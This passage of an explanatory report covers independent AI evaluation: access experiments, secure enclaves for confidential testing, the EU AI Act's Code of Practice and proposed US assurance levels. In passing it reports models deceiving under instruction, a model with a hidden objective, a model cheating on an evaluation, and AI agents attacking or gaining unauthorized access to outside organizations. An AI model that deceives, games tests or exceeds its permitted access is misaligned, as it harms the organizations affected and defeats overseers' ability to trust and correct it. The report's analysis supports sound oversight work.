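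AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to this, because many already come from the same small professional world as the people they evaluate. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of the standards organization Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't prove that anyone has softened a finding. Bak-Coleman is also hostile to the concerns that motivate many evaluators, and calls predictions of human extinction from AI "crank claims". But he is right that a conflict of interest can affect judgement before anyone notices.

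In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares, while he is still assessing it. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical, and he writes a favourable one. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, which could make such a job offer less tempting if the periods are long enough.

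Short assignments also limit how close evaluators can get to their hosts, but they leave less time to learn how a company works. Transluce's staff probably won't adopt OpenAI's outlook in six weeks, but they also can't see in that time whether OpenAI keeps its promises over a year. Nuclear inspectors can stay for several years because another inspector from the same commission will replace them, whether or not the plant's owner liked their reports.

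Embedded AI evaluators have no such assurance, since the company decides whom to invite back. Evaluators can't solve this by writing a better standard for themselves, because the developer can still refuse them. A law could give them a right to return, and Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators among five elements of the legislation he wants. Until such a law passes, either company can end the arrangement when its agreements run out.

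## Checking a secret model without exposing it: access experiments and secure hardware

Embedded evaluators see a company's secrets in person, so the company worries about what they will take away or publish. Researchers are working on two ways to reduce that risk. Some have measured how much access particular audits need, so that a company can share no more than necessary. Others have built systems that run an outsider's test on a secret model without showing the model to the outsider or the test to the company.

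### Three audits with more and less access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that jointly varied an auditor's data, computing power and access to the model. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job with a limited amount of each resource, then scored it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this for every combination of resource limits.

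Data meant the number of questions put to the model, and computing power meant the size of the probe in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next added the raw score or word probabilities behind it. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between the question and the answer), starting with those nearest the output.

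| Audit task | Models under audit | Questions | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect responses that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | about 1,200–30,000 |

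In the fairness task, each classifier answered yes or no about cases from two groups, and the probe estimated the difference between the groups' rates of yes answers. With the larger probes, asking more questions cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3.

Access to the model's internals adds little here because the gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor simply compares 50 cases from each group, with yes rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 cases from each group, the standard error falls to one point. New York's bias auditors would probably gain more from complete data on applicants than from seeing inside a hiring tool.

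In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The researchers measured success by the chance that the probe would score a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes or no answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of questions. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Adding the middle layer or asking more than about 100 questions per model barely helped.

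A careless developer was much easier to catch. When the researchers chose the substitute inputs without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

For lie detection, the researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the first hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes without hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with them. A probe 25 times as large scored at most 0.035 higher.

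### When more data can replace access

A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same quality of audit. For the language model Mistral, a probe with 3,000 replies and their word probabilities scored 0.883 at detecting lies, and a probe with 180 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.884. These combinations lie on practically the same level curve, so a developer that wanted to keep its hidden layers private could instead offer the auditor about 17 times as many replies, along with their word probabilities.

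Extra replies did not make up for the lack of hidden layers with Qwen, another of the four models. A probe with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers scored 0.884, while one with 100 replies and one hidden layer scored 0.983. Going from 1,800 replies to 3,000 had added 0.018. If the score kept rising at that rate with each doubling of the data, the auditor would need roughly 50,000 replies to close the gap, and the gains would probably shrink well before then.

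An auditor can't know in advance which of these cases applies, because drawing the curve requires full access to the model, which is what the developer and the auditor are arguing about. Goyal and colleagues hope that experiments on open models will reveal general patterns, but results differed a good deal even among their four language models. With the reply text alone, lie detection scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma.

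The results are also a poor guide to real audits. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data. The probes had ideal training material, including more than 1,000 similar models whose fairness gaps the researchers already knew. A real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know the answer. The experiment measured "computing power" only as the size of the probe, so the finding that it matters little for detecting lies doesn't show how much computing power is needed to test agents or read thousands of transcripts.

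The lie detectors also generalized poorly. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. When the lies were false answers to dangerous questions, the detectors scored near 0.5 on two of the three models tested. More training data made performance on new types of lie slightly worse on average. The detectors may partly have learned to recognize the effect of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to.

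Access may matter more when auditors don't know what they are looking for. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues staged an "auditing game" with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, investigators with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to the API did not. The game was closer to a real investigation than the probe experiment was, but it involved only a few teams, whose skill may have differed. The successful investigators had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much either would have helped alone.

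### Standard levels of access

Companies and evaluators could negotiate access more easily if they shared terms for it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

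| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, chain of thought, training snapshots, versions without safeguards | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | A minor update or low-risk model |
| 2 | Also word probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 | A large jump in ability |
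| 3 | Also full internal activity and control over how further training works | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | A release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues count reading the chain of thought as black-box access, though others call it grey-box. By their definition, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Level 1 would improve on common practice, mainly because it gives evaluators more time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The researchers think companies could already offer Level 2, since evaluators have received most of its elements at various times. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

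Giving evaluators more access increases the risk to the company. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, for instance, and further training can make a safe model dangerous. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and records of what evaluators open.

Charnock and colleagues also write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict the Mistral result. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. If one question in a million contains the trigger, an evaluator who asks 3,000 random questions has a 0.3% chance of finding it, and asking several times as many would still probably miss it. More questions do help when measuring a fairness gap, because each answer improves the estimate. Charnock and colleagues also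 accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short test by reducing random variation in the results.

Both papers therefore support choosing access to suit the claim being examined. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. A three-level scale of access is too coarse for that, but it would at least let evaluators report their access in terms readers could compare.

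### A test inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can check this statement, called an attestation, using the manufacturer's public key.

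The method also relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one number in a model changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash as a commitment, without revealing the model, and can't later substitute another model unnoticed.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these tools in a test that works as follows:

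1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies both.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave calculates hashes of the model and the test. It runs the test in a separate compartment, where neither side's code can interfere with the record.
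5. One overall score leaves the enclave, along with a signed statement that links it to the hashes. Both go into a public log.

The enclave keeps the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The developer also can't swap responses, as in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task, because the enclave itself sends the questions to the model.

Releasing only a single score also protects the model from a test designed to copy it. A percentage with two decimal places carries about 13 bits of information, while the model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype contained about 32 billion bits, even after compression.

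The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so they had to run the model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU outside it. At those speeds, a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

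The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave more than doubles that cost. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.

Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. Compression probably explains much of the difference, although the two runs also allowed different lengths of text. An enclave can certify that it made the compressed copy from the full model, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

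Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues expected to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. The larger remaining difficulty was that the GPU enclaves they considered could not spread one model over several chips, as the biggest models require.

### From stand-ins to a real secret model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested a GPU enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

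Each side first supplied fake files in the same format as its real ones. A researcher used these to write the test, and both organizations read and approved the code before the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Loading the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on the test took the other 96% or so. According to Trask and colleagues, the GPU enclave slows a calculation by less than 5%.

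In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models against confidential benchmarks (Isaac, Messing and Lum 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One evaluator, the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

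Google says it previously protected outsiders' prompts with contracts and a rule against logging them. An enclave is better because the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the company's promise. An enclave would also keep questions like FrontierMath's out of a developer's logs.

The pilot was still a modest step. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, a light model Google had released the year before. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud. They are designed to keep the cloud operator out, but Trask and colleagues point out that everyone has to trust whoever checks the attestation. The company whose model is under test should not be the one checking it.

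*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how to run such tests with OpenMined's software. Either side can start the enclave and pay for it, and each may redact some of its code before uploading it. Redaction protects trade secrets, including the model's design, which the 2024 pilot left visible. But it may mean that each side approves code it can't fully read. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

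### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model on the test, and constructs a proof that a model with that hash gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights. A developer that had used another model or altered an answer could not, in practice, produce a valid proof.

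This removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test, a one-hour test would need about six weeks of computing. Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient before anyone can depend on them for large models.

In this simple form, the proof also protects only the developer's secrets, because the developer needs the questions to run the model on them. If the evaluator got the hash before handing over the questions, the developer could not adapt that model to the test, but it would know the questions when it trained the next one. Zero-knowledge proofs would therefore suit tests that use new questions each time, such as the monthly problem sets Glazer has suggested for FrontierMath.

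### What a signed score leaves open

A valid attestation or proof shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. An enclave would still have certified scores on FrontierMath's faulty problems. Releasing only the score makes such mistakes harder to notice. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating because it could examine what the model had done. An enclave can give the evaluator full transcripts if the developer agrees, but each transcript reveals a little more about the model.

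Customers may also be using a different model from the one tested. Meta could have obtained a valid certificate for the version of Llama 4 it entered in Chatbot Arena and then released a different version. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the public service runs in an enclave too. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public log and stops if they differ. It also attaches a signed statement to every reply.

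All of a company's customers would benefit only if it ran its whole service this way. Some of the technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved. Including the system prompt is essential because the prompt can greatly affect how often a model gives harmful answers, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1.

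A public log could also discourage companies from testing many versions and reporting only the best, which Arena allowed. But this would work only if they had to log every run.

Enclaves also depend on sound hardware. Researchers have broken into them by studying patterns in encrypted memory, interrupting the processor at chosen moments, and making it misidentify where data are stored. An attestation identifies the software that started the enclave, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from unreported flaws.

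Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model. If each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, there is a one in 8,000 chance that all three are flawed and someone could forge matching results, but a 14% chance that at least one is flawed.

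A company might accept that risk to give evaluators deeper access than it otherwise would. An evaluator could put a lie-detecting probe into the enclave with the test. The probe would read the model's hidden layers there, and the evaluator would receive only its results. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a probe using 100 labelled replies and one hidden layer scored an average of 0.92, but only on a familiar type of lie.

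Enclaves are less suitable for investigations like the auditing game, in which people follow one clue to the next. An enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, so testing each new idea requires another agreement. If each agreement took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, trying 50 ideas in succession would take more than 22 hours of meetings.

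## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

Secure hardware makes it safer for a developer to let outsiders test a model, but the developer can still refuse. In the European Union, however, the AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a company that withholds it. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how companies should test their most capable models and when they should bring in outside testers.

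### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

A general-purpose model can do many tasks competently and be built into many products. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

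The requirement that outsiders do some of the evaluation comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), not from the Act. The chapter lists four risks that developers of these models must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Commission accepts following the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, but not as conclusive proof.

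The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). A company that refuses to sign must still obey the EU's AI Act, but it can propose its own way of complying, and the Act does not explicitly require it to use outside evaluators.

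In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models. The European Commission's online text of *Article 92*, which grants that power, marks any passage the Omnibus changed and shows no changes.

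### When a company may do without outside evaluators

Before release, a signatory must get qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The Code allows two exceptions.

A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on any relevant benchmark. A company's new flagship usually scores higher than the last one, so this exception should mainly cover smaller models and minor updates.

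However, a company can use a reference model that no outsider has ever tested. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify if the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so o3 could qualify.

Small gains in ability could also add up without further outside testing. A company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A model that skipped outside testing can apparently become the reference for the next one once the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has received a report on it. If each of ten updates scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would score ten points higher than the only model that outsiders had tested. The company would have to justify each step to the AI Office, which might object.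 Requiring outside testing of every reference model would solve both problems.

The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still appoints nobody, it may release the model after allowing for the extra uncertainty in its own judgement of the risk. This exception is looser and applies even to a flagship model. The Code sets a standard for the search but no rule on who controls the publication of evaluators' reports before the model's release. A company could demand the right to approve every report, be turned down by good evaluators, and release the model without an outside evaluator.

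The Code's first draft gave the AI Office a larger role. According to The Decoder, the draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. Under the final text, a company that uses an exception must give its reasons to the AI Office but doesn't have to make them public.

### Access, time and qualifications

The Code requires "adequate" access for outside evaluators. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its raw scores for possible next words, its chain of thought, and a version with few or no safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data and past test results, enough computing power, and enough engineering help. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. By comparison, METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, or about 15 business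 days.

Most of these terms are open to interpretation. The Code's definition of "appropriate" covers measures that may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three Access Levels, so a company might satisfy the Code with Level 1, the lowest. However, one of the Code's opening principles is that companies should adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, which suggests Level 2. The AI Office could settle the question by announcing the level it expects for each kind of model.

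An outside evaluator needs secure systems, expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. It must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company. The Code doesn't define when a fee counts as financial dependence. Apollo charges the companies it tests but accepts no other funding from them, so it probably qualifies. Faculty's independence is more doubtful because its owner, Accenture, has a joint business group with Anthropic.

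There are few evaluators, and the need for expertise in each risk further limits which of them qualify. METR specializes in loss of control, for example, and might not qualify to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company may need three or four evaluators for one model, all available for several weeks just before the launch.

Evaluators get firmer rights after release. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable public version of its model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. These terms would provide much of the safe harbour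 that some researchers want for testing. But the company still chooses among the applicants, and it doesn't have to give them access to a model that counts as similarly safe.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

For each model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch the model, and it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

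| Subject | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Full text | A summary, in some cases |
| Test results | All relevant results and methods, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | A high-level description, in some cases |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and the reasons for choosing them or doing without | No specific requirement |
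| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No specific requirement |

Companies have to publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

The AI Office gets random samples, which readers of a system card usually lack, but five are too few to reveal rare problems. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts at a test, five random attempts would include a case of cheating 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If it cheated in 1% of attempts, the chance would be only 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 300 would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of the rarer cheating. However, the company draws the samples, and unlike the Hugging Face investigators, the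 AI Office may not have a second record to check the selection against.

There is a good case for confidential reports, which can describe training methods, unrepaired weaknesses and ways around safeguards that nobody should publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that many such details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more would not be enough to create trust. OpenAI can ask Apollo to delete evidence from a public report, but a signatory can't withhold it from a Model Report on commercial grounds. Confidentiality may also encourage candour, since competitors and journalists won't see what a company admits. However, the body that receives the report can fine the company, and some companies may fear that more than publicity.

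The public has to trust the AI Office to read Model Reports carefully and act on them. In New York, the State Comptroller found potential violations that the city's own review of bias audits had missed. Anyone could have repeated that review, because the audits were on the companies' websites. Outside researchers can't repeat the AI Office's review of Model Reports. The AI Office could reduce the problem without exposing trade secrets by publishing a list of the models that launched without outside evaluation, along with the exception each company used.

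### How much companies publish

Companies can publish more than the Code requires, and two studies from December 2025 measured how much they published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall alone doesn't show that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, which suggests that most of this information can be published safely, although IBM isn't competing to build the most advanced models and has less to hide from rivals. xAI, which declined to sign the Code's chapter on transparency, scored 14.

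The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded 12 safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to have one. The study compared the frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria, one of which concerns whether third parties replicate a company's evaluations. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

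The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and they chose a demanding standard for a young industry. They also graded written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises would score too low. Their findings about vagueness are more useful than the rankings. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, or commit the company to acting "as appropriate", so an auditor can't establish whether the company has broken its promise.

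The Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk for each of its four named dangers, but the public may see only a summary of them. California is stricter about disclosure. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### The Commission's power to test a model

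The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself rather than rely on the company's report. Article 92 allows this when a company's answers to a formal request are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. It also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand any access that a company's employees have, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work.

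The Commission may appoint outside experts, and the company can object to them but cannot veto them. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. If every such contract disqualified an expert, the Commission would lose many of the people best able to do the work. For example, Apollo is under contract to OpenAI, and METR signs nondisclosure agreements with developers. The regulation lets the Commission weigh independence against expertise in each case.

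A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

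Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. But once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can disclose a document that a company calls confidential if it decides that the document isn't secret or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company gets notice and can object, but the Commission decides. In voluntary evaluations, the company usually decides whether to disclose its own secrets.

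### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's new powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in these matters, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. The Commission did not name the companies it had questioned, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find problems that companies leave out of their reports.

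In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents that the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient. This is a reason to doubt that companies will be candid enough unless they are compelled to be.

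According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. That could exclude the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Code is broader, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also promise to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the exemption applies, the EU has a gap much like the one in California's SB 53.

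On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have used its power to test a model yet. In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

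The Commission doesn't depend on AI developers for money or access, but it faces political pressure. Tech Policy Press reports growing criticism of the EU's digital rules from the Trump administration, with which the Commission has to negotiate on trade. If the Commission decides not to pursue OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders who can't read the companies' replies will find it hard to tell whether it lacked evidence, lacked legal authority or yielded to political pressure.

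## Licensed private auditors: proposals in the United States

No US agency has the European Commission's power to demand access to an AI model and test it. Several American proposals would leave most of that work to private auditors and have the government decide who qualifies, much as states license accountants. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Other reformers want governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems or their developers. States began passing laws on AI auditors in 2026, but so far only Illinois has required audits of the leading developers.

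### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about its developer. The auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while a riskier internal one goes unchecked, or the company might relax a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them as part of an agent that breaks work into many steps. The company might also protect its public service but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Audits at higher levels rule out more of these errors.

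| Level | Length | Access | What it should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; chain of thought; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
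| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full records of computing use; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
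| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If a company says it isn't secretly training a dangerous model, an auditor at AAL-1 would accept a signed statement. At AAL-2, an auditor would read some of the computing records and interview staff, but would probably miss a training run that the company was determined to hide.

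At AAL-3, the auditor would try to account for all the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs cover only 70 million of them, the auditor would need to find out how the other 2 million were used, because they are enough to run 10,000 chips for more than eight days.

An AAL-4 auditor wouldn't trust the logs or the chips either. Several independently selected teams would check the company's work, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to employees who revealed unrecorded computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

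They placed the best audits of January 2026 at AAL-1, which they recommended as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. METR's Frontier Risk Report and the pilots at OpenAI have since moved towards AAL-2 by letting evaluators see unreleased models and internal records. But METR still had to accept some statements it couldn't check, and the OpenAI pilots with known lengths last weeks or months, so early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3.

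Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because qualified auditors and deep access are much scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even $5 million is 1% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the strictest state rules begin to apply.

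The levels indicate how thoroughly an auditor has investigated, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude that a developer is dangerous, although a hurried reader might mistake the 3 for a good safety rating. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the results are published. That is good for safety, but unless the reports describe what the auditor first found, the public may see mostly favourable conclusions and never learn how serious the problems were.

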